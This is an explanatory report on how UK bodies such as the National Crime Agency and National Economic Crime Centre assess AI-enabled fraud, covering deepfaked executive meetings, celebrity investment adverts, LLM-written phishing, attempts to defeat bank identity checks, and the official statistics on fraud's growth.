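# The UK National Crime Agency and National Economic Crime Centre on AI-enabled fraud and deepfakes

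## Who deals with fraud in the UK, and how the threat is measured

AI-enabled fraud is fraud in which criminals use artificial intelligence to produce text, images, audio, video or documents, or to automate part of the work. British officials writing about it repeatedly mention three AI tools. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from enormous quantities of text to produce language like a person's. Criminals can use one to write phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails and texts that try to obtain passwords, card details or money. A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. Voice cloning produces synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice.

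Prosecutors can charge AI-enabled fraud under existing fraud law. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, they bring most fraud cases under the Fraud Act 2006. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for official figures, summarises the Act as covering anyone who dishonestly makes a false representation, intending to gain by it or to cause someone else a loss. A faked video of a finance director is a false representation, just as a forged letter is. The bodies that deal with fraud in general therefore also deal with AI-enabled fraud, and most of the relevant figures cover all fraud.

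### Who does what

The National Crime Agency (NCA) has led the UK's work against serious and organised crime since 2013. It takes on complex and high-value fraud cases, many of which have links abroad, and coordinates investigations in the UK and overseas. The government set up the National Economic Crime Centre (NECC) within the NCA in 2018 because responsibility for economic crime was split among too many bodies. Police forces, the tax authority, the financial regulators and the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes some of the largest cases, each held part of the intelligence and powers, so they needed one body to set common priorities and decide who would act on what.

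The centre is small for that job. At the end of the 2025/26 financial year it employed the equivalent of 129 full-time staff, according to the National Crime Agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*. During the year it also had 16 secondees from ten partner organisations, including the City of London Police, HM Revenue & Customs, the regulators Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, and one bank, Standard Chartered. Its staff and secondees cover money laundering as well as fraud. The centre therefore relies on other organisations for much of what it achieves. It runs national campaigns of arrests with the police, pools data with banks, and sends industry warnings called Alerts, 13 of them in 2025/26. An Amber Alert is a restricted warning to industry partners about one specific threat.

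The National Crime Agency (NCA) counts its own results and those of other agencies in "disruptions", which are activities with evidenced impact on a criminal threat. Its examples are an arrest, the seizure of assets, the takedown of a website, and better public resilience after an education campaign. Because these achievements are so different, the agency also grades disruptions by impact and reports the major and moderate ones separately.

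The City of London Police, the force for London's financial district, is also the national lead force for fraud in England and Wales. It runs Report Fraud, the national service for reporting fraud and cyber crime, which replaced Action Fraud on 4 December 2025. Staff there analyse the reports and pass viable cases to police forces, so a report does not by itself start an investigation. The 43 territorial forces of England and Wales do most of the investigating. Victims in Northern Ireland generally use Report Fraud too, while those in Scotland report directly to Police Scotland.

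The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, sets fraud policy, and the Home Secretary is accountable for tackling fraud against individuals and businesses. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) describes this division of labour and the government's plan to replace it by giving overall responsibility for fraud to a new National Police Service, which will absorb the NCA.

Three regulators oversee the services that fraudsters use. Ofcom regulates telephone networks and, under the Online Safety Act, online platforms, so its remit includes spoofed calls and fraudulent posts. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms, supervises their defences against fraud, and can act against people who commit or facilitate it. The Payment Systems Regulator wrote the rules that require banks to repay many victims.

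### The kinds of fraud

The NCA ranks four types of fraud as the most harmful in the UK:

- **Courier fraud:** the criminal persuades a victim to hand over cash, cards or valuables to someone posing as a courier.
- **Investment fraud:** the criminal misleads people into putting money into fake or high-risk schemes.
- **Payment diversion fraud:** the criminal tricks a business or person into sending a payment to an account the criminal controls, often by posing as a manager or supplier.
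- **Romance fraud:** the criminal poses as a romantic partner, builds up trust, and then manipulates the victim into sending money or personal data.

They make up a fairly small share of all frauds but rank high because of the harm they do to each victim. All four also depend on persuading someone to trust a stranger or to believe that a worthless scheme is genuine, and imitating another person's face or voice might make that easier.

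Banks divide fraud differently, by who makes the payment. In authorised fraud, usually called authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal deceives the victim into making a bank transfer. In unauthorised fraud, the criminal gets into an account or uses a card without the victim's knowledge. If someone is tricked into reading out a one-time passcode to a caller posing as their bank, the loss still counts as unauthorised because the criminal makes the payment. Criminals can use deepfakes in both types of fraud. The Home Office is concerned about their use to gain access to customers' accounts and to impersonate people whom victims trust.

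The distinction between authorised and unauthorised fraud affects the victim's chances of getting the money back. Since October 2024 banks have had to reimburse most authorised push payment (APP) fraud within the scope of the regulator's scheme, and in its first year victims recovered 88 per cent of the money lost in such cases, or £173 million. Unauthorised fraud, in which the victim is not persuaded to make the payment, accounted for £371.8 million of the £629.3 million that criminals stole in the first half of 2025, according to banking industry figures.

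### How much fraud there is

Fraud is the most common crime in England and Wales. In the year to September 2025 there were an estimated 4.15 million incidents against individuals, 45 per cent of all crime estimated by the national crime survey, and about one adult in 14 was a victim. The NCA and the Home Office have both used this estimate in 2026. In October 2026 the Office for National Statistics published a newer estimate of 4.5 million incidents for the year to June 2026, about 46 per cent of the 9.7 million crimes estimated. Scotland's survey shows a similar pattern, with fraud at 38 per cent of offences in 2023/24.

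Most of these incidents are very different from the four high-harm types. About 2.8 million of the 4.5 million were bank and credit account fraud, which usually means somebody obtained or used a victim's card or account details. Many victims lose no money in the end. For the year to March 2025, when the estimate was 4.2 million, the Office for National Statistics found that about 3 million incidents involved a loss and that victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of them. But the Home Office estimates that around 75,000 frauds in the year to March 2024 cost the victim £10,000 or more.

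The figures for individuals exclude fraud against businesses. A separate government survey in 2024 found that one in four UK businesses with more than one employee had experienced fraud in the previous twelve months. It estimated 6.04 million incidents, more than the number against individuals.

The usual figure for the cost of fraud is £14.4 billion, which includes more than the money criminals took. Cornwell and Watkins (2026), in *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*, calculated it for the Home Office by adding up what banks and other businesses in England and Wales spent to prevent fraud (£5.0 billion), the harm to victims (£8.0 billion), and what the police, courts and banks spent in response (£1.4 billion). Fraud against individuals accounts for £9.2 billion of the total and fraud against businesses for £5.2 billion. Individuals lost £3.2 billion to fraudsters.

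Another £1.9 billion is emotional harm, which covers only fear, anxiety and depression. For each of these, the calculation multiplies the likelihood that a victim suffers it, the fraction of their quality of life that it takes away, its duration in years, and £70,000, the official value of one year in full health. Anxiety that took away a tenth of a person's quality of life for a tenth of a year would count as £700.

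Cornwell and Watkins think their total is probably too low. They left out fraud against the public sector, which another department handles, and they warn that the survey of businesses may have missed rare but very costly frauds. They were also cautious with the largest individual losses, counting every loss above £40,000 as £60,000. That is sensible for a national average, but it makes the total poorly suited to detecting a handful of enormous frauds, and a convincing impersonation of a company's managers could well produce one.

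### Three sources of numbers

Nearly every claim about fraud in the UK goes back to one of three sources, and they do not count the same thing.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales is the best of these sources for the overall level of fraud. Interviewers ask a sample of people aged 16 and over, face to face, what crimes they have experienced in the past twelve months, so the results include frauds that nobody reported. They exclude frauds against businesses, frauds against people in care homes, student halls or prisons, and frauds the victim never noticed. Because the survey uses a sample, even sizeable changes can be noise. The estimate for the year to September 2025 was 295,000 higher than the previous year's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The survey is also slow compared with the pace of change in AI tools, since interviews for the "year ending June 2026" asked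 about crimes as far back as July 2024. Its categories (bank and credit account fraud, consumer and retail fraud, advance fee fraud, and "other", which includes investment fraud) describe the type of fraud, not the technology used.

Report Fraud relies on victims coming forward, and they reported 348,944 frauds to it directly in the year to June 2026. By one official estimate, only 14 per cent of fraud reaches the police or the national reporting service. Unlike the Crime Survey, Report Fraud takes reports from companies as well as individuals, but many companies keep quiet for fear of damaging their reputation. The count can also change for reasons unrelated to crime, and the Office for National Statistics attributes some of the latest increase to improvements in the reporting system. The figures have lacked the regulator's accreditation since 2014, when the regulator found that the underlying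 data might not be reliable.

UK Finance, the trade association for banks and payment firms, publishes figures twice a year on the number of fraud cases its members have recorded and the money involved. These are the best figures for payments, and UK Finance is the only one of the three sources that tracks authorised and unauthorised losses separately. But it represents about 300 firms, and the Office for Statistics Regulation points out that not every financial organisation belongs to it or to Cifas, a fraud prevention service that also shares its members' cases with the police. A bank may also have no record that cash handed to a courier was lost to fraud unless the victim tells the bank. Separately from its loss figures, UK Finance passes intelligence reports to Report Fraud. These reports rose by 79 per cent in the year to June 2026, to around a million, mainly because its members had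 become more involved in the scheme.

The average loss differs widely between sources. It is £318 per case in UK Finance's data for the year to June 2025, £1,008 in Cornwell and Watkins's estimate from the Crime Survey for 2023/24, and £10,300 among reports to Action Fraud in the year to October 2025. The sources cover different periods, but they differ far more in which cases they include. Banks log every small misuse of a card, while people who report to Action Fraud have often lost a great deal, and a few reports of losses in the millions raise the average.

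The Crime Survey, the most reliable statistic, excludes payment diversion fraud against companies by design. It would therefore miss even a very large loss to a criminal using a deepfake of a manager. Report Fraud includes such a case only if the company reports it, and UK Finance includes it only if a member bank handled the payment and recorded it as fraud.

### What the NCA means by "likely"

The NCA draws on all three sources, and on intelligence that it does not publish, for its yearly public assessment of organised crime. Its National Assessments Centre writes the document. The latest edition, the National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026), deals mainly with January to December 2025. Its authors express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary, the "probability yardstick", which intelligence analysts across government share:

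| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The National Crime Agency judges it "likely" that the threat from investment fraud kept growing in 2025, which leaves a 25 to 45 per cent chance that it did not. "Highly likely" leaves a 10 to 20 per cent chance of error. The yardstick covers only the probability that a statement is true, so a threat that is "almost certainly" growing may be growing slowly. Some of the agency's statements use no yardstick term, so readers cannot convert them into probabilities. One is its forecast that large language models and sophisticated deepfakes "will enhance" the ways in which criminals engage fraud victims.

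## How criminals use AI: a faked video meeting, celebrity adverts, phishing and identity checks

The National Assessments Centre (2026), in its *Fraud assessment 2025*, judges it "highly likely" that criminals already use deepfakes, cloned voices and language models, and that they fit the tool to the victim. Fraudsters target the general public with videos and websites meant to draw in as many people as possible, and large companies with tailored attacks that use deepfakes and cloned voices. Mass targeting makes commercial sense for a fake advert because it costs about the same to make however many people see it. A fake of one company's finance director is of little use anywhere else, so it pays only if a single victim can send a great deal of money.

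### A faked meeting in Hong Kong

The NCA's example of a tailored attack is a payment diversion fraud in which a finance worker sent £20 million to criminals after an online meeting with deepfaked colleagues. The worker was in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a design and engineering firm based in London, and the Hong Kong police, not the NCA, investigated. The NCA dates the fraud to February 2024, when the police made it public, but they had received the report on 29 January, according to the news site HKFP (2024). The police did not name the company at first, but Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim, the South China Morning Post reported.

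The fraud began with a message in the name of the chief financial officer at the UK headquarters, according to The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting*. The employee's doubts faded, China Daily (2024) reported, when he saw the finance chief and several colleagues on a video conference. Everyone else on the call was fake. He then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five bank accounts in Hong Kong, according to the design magazine Dezeen. He discovered the fraud only when he checked with the head office in Britain.

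AI played a smaller part in the fraud than this suggests. Baron Chan, a senior officer in the police's cyber security and technology crime bureau, said the fraudsters had prepared the fakes in advance from video and audio of the executives on YouTube. HKFP reported that the recordings involved no dialogue with the victim, so the fake executives could not have answered his questions. The fraudsters gave their instructions, ended the conference and sent further payment orders by instant message. Arup told Fortune (2024) that the criminals had not compromised any of its internal systems.

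AI therefore mattered at one point, when the faked meeting reassured a suspicious employee. The opening message, the follow-up instructions and the bank accounts set up to receive the money were all typical of payment diversion fraud, which criminals have long committed by email alone. But the meeting was decisive, because without it the employee might well have trusted his initial suspicion.

The Hong Kong government counted only three frauds involving deepfakes among those reported to police from January to November 2024. In one of them, in May, an employee of another multinational sent HK$4 million after a similar meeting with a fake finance chief, China Daily reported.

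American prosecutors have since described fraudsters who apparently used AI in live conversation. In November 2026 they announced charges against three men accused of stealing about $129 million from companies around the world. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the men would email a company's accounting department in the name of its chief executive and ask for help with a confidential transaction. They would then arrange a phone or video call and use AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes appearance. Next they would refer the employee to a lawyer at a major firm, whom they also impersonated, for instructions on where to send the money.

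*CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) reports that a British technology company allegedly lost $11.5 million this way. UK authorities detained one of the three men in September 2026, and the United States has requested the extradition of all three. If the allegations are accurate, the scheme combined new and old methods, since one defendant played the lawyer using a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call".

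Fraudsters also used a clone of a lawyer's voice and a fake WhatsApp identity to obtain $108 million in transfers from the Italian bank Fideuram, according to IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026). About €36 million has not been recovered. The lawyer probably served the same purpose as the extra colleagues in Hong Kong. An employee who doubts the boss's message gets confirmation from a seemingly separate person, and AI makes that second person easy to add.

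### Celebrity adverts and sham trading platforms

Investment fraud accounts for the largest share of reports in which victims tell the police that AI played a part, according to the City of London Police's first annual assessment of Report Fraud, which covers 2025/26. Victims commonly described AI-generated videos in which trusted public figures appeared to endorse an investment.

One victim's account follows the usual sequence. The victim saw a social media video in which a well-known celebrity appeared to promote an investment, and put money in. The fraudsters then showed the victim a trading platform with apparent profits and encouraged further payments. The victim only later came across warnings suggesting that the video was AI-made and linked to a scam.

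AI's main role in this case was at the start, in making a celebrity appear to endorse the offer. Fraudsters faked endorsements before deepfakes existed, using a photograph and some invented quotations. A video in which the celebrity seems to speak is harder to dismiss, and making one no longer requires an actor or a film editor. The National Assessments Centre says criminals also use generative AI to build websites, so it may have helped with the platform too. But a sham platform can display false profits without AI, and in this account the request for more money came after those profits appeared.

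The account is also weaker evidence of AI use than the Hong Kong case, in which police examined how the criminals had made the fakes. This victim inferred that AI was involved from warnings published by others, and many reports probably rest on a similar inference. A victim who never finds such a warning may blame the celebrity or bad luck in the markets.

Investment fraud has also been growing for other reasons. The National Crime Agency judges it highly likely that a key factor is the public's belief that they can profit from cryptocurrency, whose leading coins reached record prices between March and October 2025. It also points to online adverts, which let criminals reach many people. A deepfake makes such an advert more persuasive, but the advert still needs people who hope to get rich and a platform willing to carry it.

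In *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025*, the City of London Police describe "recovery fraud" as a growing concern. Criminals approach people who have already lost money and offer to get it back, usually for a fee. They can do this without AI, using only a list of earlier victims.

### Phishing, translation and romance fraud

The National Assessments Centre judges that phishing is likely the most common way for organised criminals to begin an attack on people and businesses in the UK. The victim gets an email or text that seems to come from a bank, a delivery firm or a colleague. Many criminals buy a ready-made "phishing kit", which spares them most of the technical work. The centre considers it highly likely that language models, used with these kits, are producing "a significant growth in the volume and sophistication of phishing".

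The National Crime Agency attributes part of this to the loss of warning signs, writing that translation tools and better scripts reduce victims' ability to recognise fraud. It does not list the signs, but the obvious candidates are the misspellings, odd phrasing and generic greetings that banks and the police have taught people to look for. Misspellings and odd phrasing often meant that the criminal was working in a foreign language, and a generic greeting showed that the message had gone to thousands of people. A language model can write fluent English for a criminal who speaks none, and it can tailor each message using whatever the criminal knows about the recipient.

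Before these tools existed, fraudsters had to choose between studying one target to write a careful letter and sending the same clumsy text to a million addresses. Automation lets them send careful, tailored messages in bulk. The agency thinks that tailored emails also help criminals get past filters designed to detect malicious ones. For example, a filter that looks for many copies of one text finds fewer matches when every email is worded differently.

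The National Crime Agency observed that cybercriminals from English-speaking countries, including the UK, had an advantage in deceiving people into giving up access to company systems, because they were native speakers and understood their victims. AI translation should narrow that advantage, but it was still noticeable in 2025, which suggests that fluent text alone does not make a foreign criminal sound like a colleague, particularly on the phone.

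Even with a perfect phishing message, a criminal still needs contact details, often from a data breach, and a fake site or a phone call to collect passwords. Many banks also send one-time passcodes, so the criminal must persuade the victim to reveal one or take control of the victim's phone number. When the NCA explains the recent rise in fraud with stolen card details, it mentions data bought online and victims who gave away their passcodes. It does not mention AI there, although AI may have helped to persuade some of those victims.

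Romance fraud depends on language even more, because the criminal has to keep up a conversation for weeks or months. Translation and scripts make this easier for criminals who don't share the victim's language or culture, and in at least one of the Hong Kong cases fraudsters used deepfakes for online dating. The rest is still patient manipulation followed by requests for money, which takes a lot of labour. In 2025 investigators discovered a criminal group in Ghana that was forcing more than 200 trafficked people to carry out romance fraud, which suggests that software could not do the whole job.

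The National Crime Agency thinks AI companion apps, which offer users a simulated friend or partner, are likely to create opportunities for romance fraud and extortion. In a 2025 UK survey, 36 per cent of respondents had used an AI companion at least once. The agency also expects organised criminals to develop their own companion apps to extract sensitive personal information, though it gives no example of a group that has done so.

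### Getting past a bank's identity checks

Criminals also use AI to deceive banks, whose customer due diligence is supposed to establish who is opening an account. When somebody applies on a phone, two automated checks often replace the clerk who used to look at a passport. For the document check, the applicant photographs a passport or driving licence, and software looks for signs of forgery and inconsistent details. For the liveness check, the applicant films their own face. Software compares it with the photograph on the document and tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. The applicant may have to turn their head, for instance, which a printed photograph cannot do.

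AI can help a criminal get past both checks, by altering or inventing the document and by producing a moving face to match it. The application looks normal to the bank, but it may use a real person's identity or a "synthetic" one that belongs to nobody. The bank has to discover a synthetic identity unaided, because there is no real person who might eventually notice an unfamiliar account and complain.

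In October 2024 the NECC issued an Amber Alert to financial firms, *The use of artificial intelligence to bypass 'customer due diligence' checks* (reference 0752-NECC). A second edition (0801-NECC) followed in April 2026. Both came through the Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, in which the authorities and financial firms share information, and both are restricted to its members. One public summary is in UKFIU's *SARs in Action* (2026), a magazine from the NCA unit that receives firms' reports of suspicious activity. In it, NECC staff write that the second edition used members' data to estimate the scale of the problem and confirmed that the threat is current, "not a theoretical one", but they do not publish the estimate.

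The most informative finding comes from an undated notice by the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms in England and Wales. *Be aware of clients using AI to bypass identity checks* reports that firms had detected AI in forged or altered documents and in deepfakes meant to deceive liveness tests. Most attempts failed, but some succeeded. The notice describes an alert whose content matches the second edition, so the finding should not be credited to the 2024 alert.

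Firms can only count the attempts they notice, so "most attempts fail" may be too reassuring. They recognise a blocked application at once but count a successful one only if something later exposes it, so the true success rate could be higher than the detected one. Even a low rate can make the attempts worthwhile, because a criminal loses little when an application is rejected and software can help to prepare the next.

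A successful application gives the criminal an account, which most of the frauds described above need to receive the victim's money. According to the UKFIU magazine, criminals have used accounts opened with AI-manipulated images or video to help commit various frauds and to launder the proceeds of drug trafficking and other crimes. Once the account is open, the criminal can use it without AI. Criminals can also get accounts in older ways, such as paying an account's genuine owner to let them use it. No public evidence shows how the criminals in the Hong Kong case obtained their five accounts.

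The same weakness affects anyone who meets customers only on a screen. The SRA advises law firms to consider the heightened risk of using video calls to identify a client, and to find out whether their electronic checks protect them against deepfakes. Some banks have also used customers' voices to identify them. The City of London Police report that some victims believe criminals cloned their voices to get through telephone banking security. If they are right, criminals can empty an account without speaking to its owner. But the police present this only as the victims' belief, and a victim who was not on the call has little way of knowing what the bank heard.

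### Has AI created new kinds of fraud?

The National Assessments Centre writes that criminals currently use generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video, to enhance existing threats "rather than create entirely new ones". The City of London Police also say that criminals use AI to support existing types of fraud.

Fraudsters posed as company bosses, invented celebrity endorsements, sent phishing emails and forged passports before these AI tools existed. In each of the four uses, AI has made one or two steps cheaper or more convincing, but the criminal still has to find a victim, invent a reason to pay and collect the money.

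The liveness check comes closest to an exception, because a deepfake can supply the moving face that a forger with a good fake passport could not easily produce. Even this fits a familiar pattern of criminals adapting to each new control, as the centre notes they did with one-time passcodes. Criminal companion apps would be a harder case, because the victim might knowingly form an attachment to a machine, leaving no false human identity to uncover.

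The usual categories of fraud, however, are based on the lie and the payment, so a deepfaked boss who asks for a transfer falls into the same category as any other impostor who does so. AI could make payment diversion ten times as common without creating a new type of fraud. The National Crime Agency's judgement that AI has not created new types of fraud is therefore compatible with its more dramatic assessment for 2026. There it says that technological change, including AI, is "no longer simply an enabler" of organised crime and is almost certainly reshaping it at scale.

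Because these frauds resemble older ones, some old precautions still work. The employee in Hong Kong uncovered the fraud by checking with head office, though only after the fifteenth transfer. The same check would have exposed a forged letter.

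## How fast AI-enabled fraud is growing: the official assessments and counts

No official statistic measures how much fraud in the UK involves AI. The closest is a count of victims' reports that mention AI. These rose fivefold in a year but still make up fewer than one in 300 fraud reports. The NCA's language about technology has become much stronger since 2024. General fraud figures do not record whether AI was used, but they can show whether the types of fraud that AI should make easier are growing. Investment fraud is growing, but several kinds of impersonation fraud have declined.

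### From "low prevalence" to "driving"

In November 2024 Alex Murray, the NCA's director of threat leadership, raised concerns at a police chiefs' conference about "heists" in which fraudsters use deepfakes to pose as company executives. He called this a "high cost, low prevalence crime" and said he personally knew of dozens of cases in the UK, according to the Guardian's *AI increasingly used for sextortion, scams and child abuse*. The newspaper dated the first such fraud, apparently against a British energy firm, to 2019. The dozens of cases could include failed attempts.

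Murray was describing one rare kind of fraud, and the NCA's later statements are much broader. In its 2025 assessment, the agency judged that the overall threat from fraud had increased during 2024. By March 2026, the National Assessments Centre thought it almost certain that criminals would increasingly adopt deepfakes, language models and voice cloning. The centre cites a 2025 NCA intelligence report, *Update on the Threat from Generative AI Enabled Fraud*, for its claims about current use, including the growth in phishing. The centre publishes no figures for how often criminals use these tools.

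Graeme Biggar, director general of the National Crime Agency, wrote in his foreword to the agency's 2026 strategic assessment that technology "is driving a large-scale transformation" in organised crime.

He uses "technology" to mean far more than AI. The agency's first example of the transformation is social media, which helps offenders find victims and recruit specialists, and it also discusses drones and the chemical concealment of cocaine. It writes that offenders' adoption of AI tools "will enhance and enable" organised crime, which still describes AI as an enabler. The official wording has therefore changed since 2024 partly because the subject has widened from deepfaked executives to all technology in all organised crime.

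### No change in threat, more harm

In the same assessment, the agency judged whether the threat and harm from nine kinds of organised crime had changed between October 2024 and September 2025. For fraud, it recorded "no change" in threat and an "increase" in harm.

This result is odd given the foreword. The agency believes AI has been most visible in child abuse imagery and in making fraud more effective, yet it scored the threat from both crimes as unchanged. The three threats it thought had increased were drugs, organised immigration crime and illicit finance. It attributes the first two increases largely to new smuggling methods and rising demand. Technology may well be the main driver of organised crime over several years, as the agency maintains, but it did not raise that year's fraud score.

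The threat and harm scores measure different things. When it explains its cybercrime score, the agency treats threat as criminals' intent, capability and opportunity, and harm as what their attacks did to victims. Harm from fraud can therefore rise without criminals becoming more capable, for example if the same methods reach people with larger savings. The assessment concentrates on what changed during the year, so a threat scored "no change" may still be high.

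The agency based its threat score partly on the Crime Survey, which estimated that fraud rose by 295,000 offences, or 7.6 per cent, in the year to September 2025. The rise was not statistically significant, meaning that its margin of error included zero. If that margin is symmetrical, it also included a rise of about 15 per cent. The agency's wording, "no evidence of a substantial change", is accurate, but it does not mean that fraud stayed level.

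Monthly reports to the police showed no clearer trend. They peaked in July and October 2025, then fell back to their level at the start of the year. Frauds filed under "none of the above" contributed to both peaks.

The evidence for greater harm is mostly about investment fraud. The agency cites UK Finance data in which losses rose 55 per cent, from £63.0 million in the first half of 2024 to £97.7 million in the first half of 2025. Biggar also attributes the increase in harm to "romance investment frauds", online enablers and more sophisticated social engineering (manipulating people into giving away money or information).

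Other official statements appear to contradict the "no change" score mostly because they cover different periods and use different definitions. The National Assessments Centre judged it likely that the fraud threat to individuals and businesses increased from 2023 to 2025. A threat that rose in 2024 and then held steady would fit both that judgement and the agency's yearly scores. The government left out "likely" on the web page that introduces the centre's document and wrote that the threat "has increased", which hides the centre's uncertainty.

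The NECC's annual report for 2025/26 states that victim numbers rose significantly. The report covers the year to March 2026, which ends six months after the period the agency scored. "Significantly" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the rise was large or that it was statistically significant. The Crime Survey's increase of 295,000 frauds in a year was large but not statistically significant.

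### Investment fraud has doubled since 2023

Bank data show more clearly that investment fraud is growing. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts losses at a record £221.5 million in 2025, up 40 per cent on 2024 and about twice the £107.8 million lost in 2023. Cases rose more slowly, by 26 per cent to 14,893, so the average loss also grew. Criminals took another £126.3 million in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

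Half-yearly figures give a better idea of the pace:

| Period | Investment fraud losses |
|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | £63.0 million |
| July–December 2024 | £95.1 million |
| January–June 2025 | £97.7 million |
| July–December 2025 | £123.8 million |
| January–June 2026 | £126.3 million |

The second-half figures are the annual totals minus the first-half figures. They are approximate because UK Finance revises its data, sometimes by a lot. It originally reported total fraud losses of £629.3 million for the first half of 2025, but Business Quarter reports an 8 per cent rise to £659.5 million for the first half of 2026, which implies a revised 2025 figure of about £610 million.

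Even so, losses seem to have risen in steps rather than accelerated steadily. They jumped in the second half of 2024 and again in the second half of 2025, and hardly moved in between. The 55 per cent rise that the agency cites compares a half-year before the first jump with one after it. The equivalent comparison for 2026 shows a rise of about 29 per cent.

The dates are also imprecise, because UK Finance's members log a loss when they confirm the fraud, and victims of investment and romance fraud can take years to realise what has happened. Many of the cases logged in 2025 probably began earlier, some perhaps before good deepfake tools were widely available. But UK Finance thinks the delay alone cannot explain the rise.

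It attributes the growth in investment fraud to adverts and social media posts that promise large returns. Some of those are deepfakes of celebrities, but the banks do not record how many. The longer series is a reason not to assume that AI explains most of the change. Losses reached £171.7 million in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and then fell by more than a third over the next two years. Generative AI did not cause those swings, and the cryptocurrency prices that the NCA mentions could cause similar ones now.

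Two companies that sell fraud detection to banks, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, blame AI more directly in a foreword to UK Finance's report, writing that criminals use it to "scale and refine attacks". BioCatch's data from nine UK financial institutions show 62 per cent more attempted scams in 2025, and the companies put the increase in phishing attempts at 140 per cent. The phishing figure fits the National Assessments Centre's judgement that phishing is growing fast. But counts of attempts don't show whether a language model or a person wrote the messages, and both companies have a commercial interest in the problem.

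### Losses to impersonation have fallen

If deepfakes and cloned voices were already causing large losses nationally, those losses would most likely appear in frauds where the criminal poses as someone the victim trusts. UK Finance groups these under "malicious redirection", in which the victim means to pay a genuine person or organisation and the criminal diverts the money. Their share of authorised push payment (APP) losses fell from more than half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025.

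In 2025, losses to criminals posing as the police or bank staff fell to £55.5 million, and losses to other impersonators fell to £36.9 million. Losses to fraud with false invoices and payment instructions were £41.3 million. All three were at their lowest since 2020.

CEO fraud, the category closest to Murray's "heists", cost only £5.6 million in 2025, the least since 2021. UK Finance counts payments by companies of every size, including transfers abroad, so no member bank can have recorded a CEO fraud in 2025 as large as Arup's £20 million loss. The figure supports Murray's "low prevalence" but offers little sign of the high cost. However, it would miss a British company defrauded through an overseas office, as Arup was.

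Criminals may also have used cloned voices in telephone banking fraud, as some victims suspect. But losses from this type of fraud fell by 53 per cent in 2025, to £7.9 million, the lowest ever reported. UK Finance considers voice recognition software an effective defence, but also notes that fewer customers now bank by phone. The victims may be right, but successful voice-cloning attacks on telephone banking cannot yet be adding much to the national total.

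The fall in impersonation fraud in the first half of 2025 does not prove that AI impersonation is ineffective, because AI could have made each attempt more convincing while better defences stopped more of them. Banks now check whether the name a customer enters matches the receiving account, and they show warnings before a payment goes through. UK Finance (2025) also credited education campaigns with part of the fall.

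Those defences do less against investment fraud, because victims trust the person they are paying and tend to ignore the warnings. The first payments are also often small, so they do not look unusual to the bank. This is a good reason to expect the two kinds of fraud to move in opposite directions even if no criminal used AI.

Figures on stolen and invented identities are mixed. UK Finance reported that losses from card accounts opened by criminals with stolen or fake documents fell by 17 per cent in 2025, to £16.1 million. But *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that firms filed more than 220,000 cases with the National Fraud Database between January and June 2026, a record for the first half of a year. Cifas, which runs the database, found that account takeover and identity fraud were driving the surge. Its figures cover a later period and include firms outside banking,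 so both results may be right. The growth in identity cases is consistent with the NECC's warnings about AI and identity checks, though the total does not separate out cases involving AI.

### Reports that name AI

Only one published official series counts AI-enabled fraud separately. The City of London Police found 956 reports in 2025/26 in which the victim identified AI as a factor, up 395 per cent from 193 the year before. Losses in those reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million.

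Losses rose eightfold because reports rose fivefold and the average loss grew from about £6,200 to £10,000. The first year had only 193 reports, so a few large losses could have changed its average considerably. The later average for reports mentioning AI is close to the £10,300 average loss among people who reported any kind of fraud to Action Fraud in the year to October 2025.

The reported losses that victims linked to AI are small compared with total losses to investment fraud, the type that accounts for the largest share of the AI reports. Victims reported losing £879.8 million to investment fraud in 2025, according to the City of London Police, or about £25,400 per report. The £9.6 million linked to AI equals 1.1 per cent of that sum, though the comparison is rough because the AI figure covers April 2025 to March 2026. The AI figure also includes other types of fraud, so the share of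 reported investment losses that victims linked to AI must be lower.

The 1 per cent figure probably understates AI's role in investment fraud, because the count includes a fraud only if the victim realises that it was one, suspects AI, reports it and mentions the suspicion. A good deepfake gives its victim no reason to suspect anything. Someone who answers a phishing email has almost no way of telling whether a language model wrote it, and a bank customer never sees the forged passport that a criminal used to open the receiving account. The count therefore over-represents the most noticeable uses of AI, such as celebrity videos that later attract public warnings.

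Under-reporting lowers the count further. If victims of AI-enabled fraud reported it at the 14 per cent rate estimated for fraud in general, 956 reports would correspond to roughly 6,800 frauds. That calculation doesn't account for victims who fail to recognise that AI was used, and nobody knows how many there are. Companies also keep some losses quiet, and a single loss the size of Arup's would have tripled the year's total losses.

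The growth rate, by contrast, may be too high. Deepfakes received heavy publicity during these two years, so a victim in 2026 was more likely to think of AI than one in 2024. Because so few reports mention AI, a slight change in what victims think to write can multiply the number. Some people may also blame AI for a fraud that did not use it. The switch to Report Fraud came two-thirds of the way through the second year, and any change in how the service asks for or searches information could also have affected the count.

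The police attribute a 29 per cent rise in romance fraud reports in 2025 partly to victims' greater awareness and confidence in reporting, according to FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year* (2026). They also say that more fraud is not the only reason for a 31 per cent rise in investment fraud reports.

UK Finance's member banks logged 22 per cent more romance fraud cases and 26 per cent more investment fraud cases in 2025, so most of the increase in police reports of those two types was probably real. UK Finance has no category for AI, so nobody can check the fivefold rise against the banks' records.

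## The Online Crime Centre, overseas raids and the limits of enforcement

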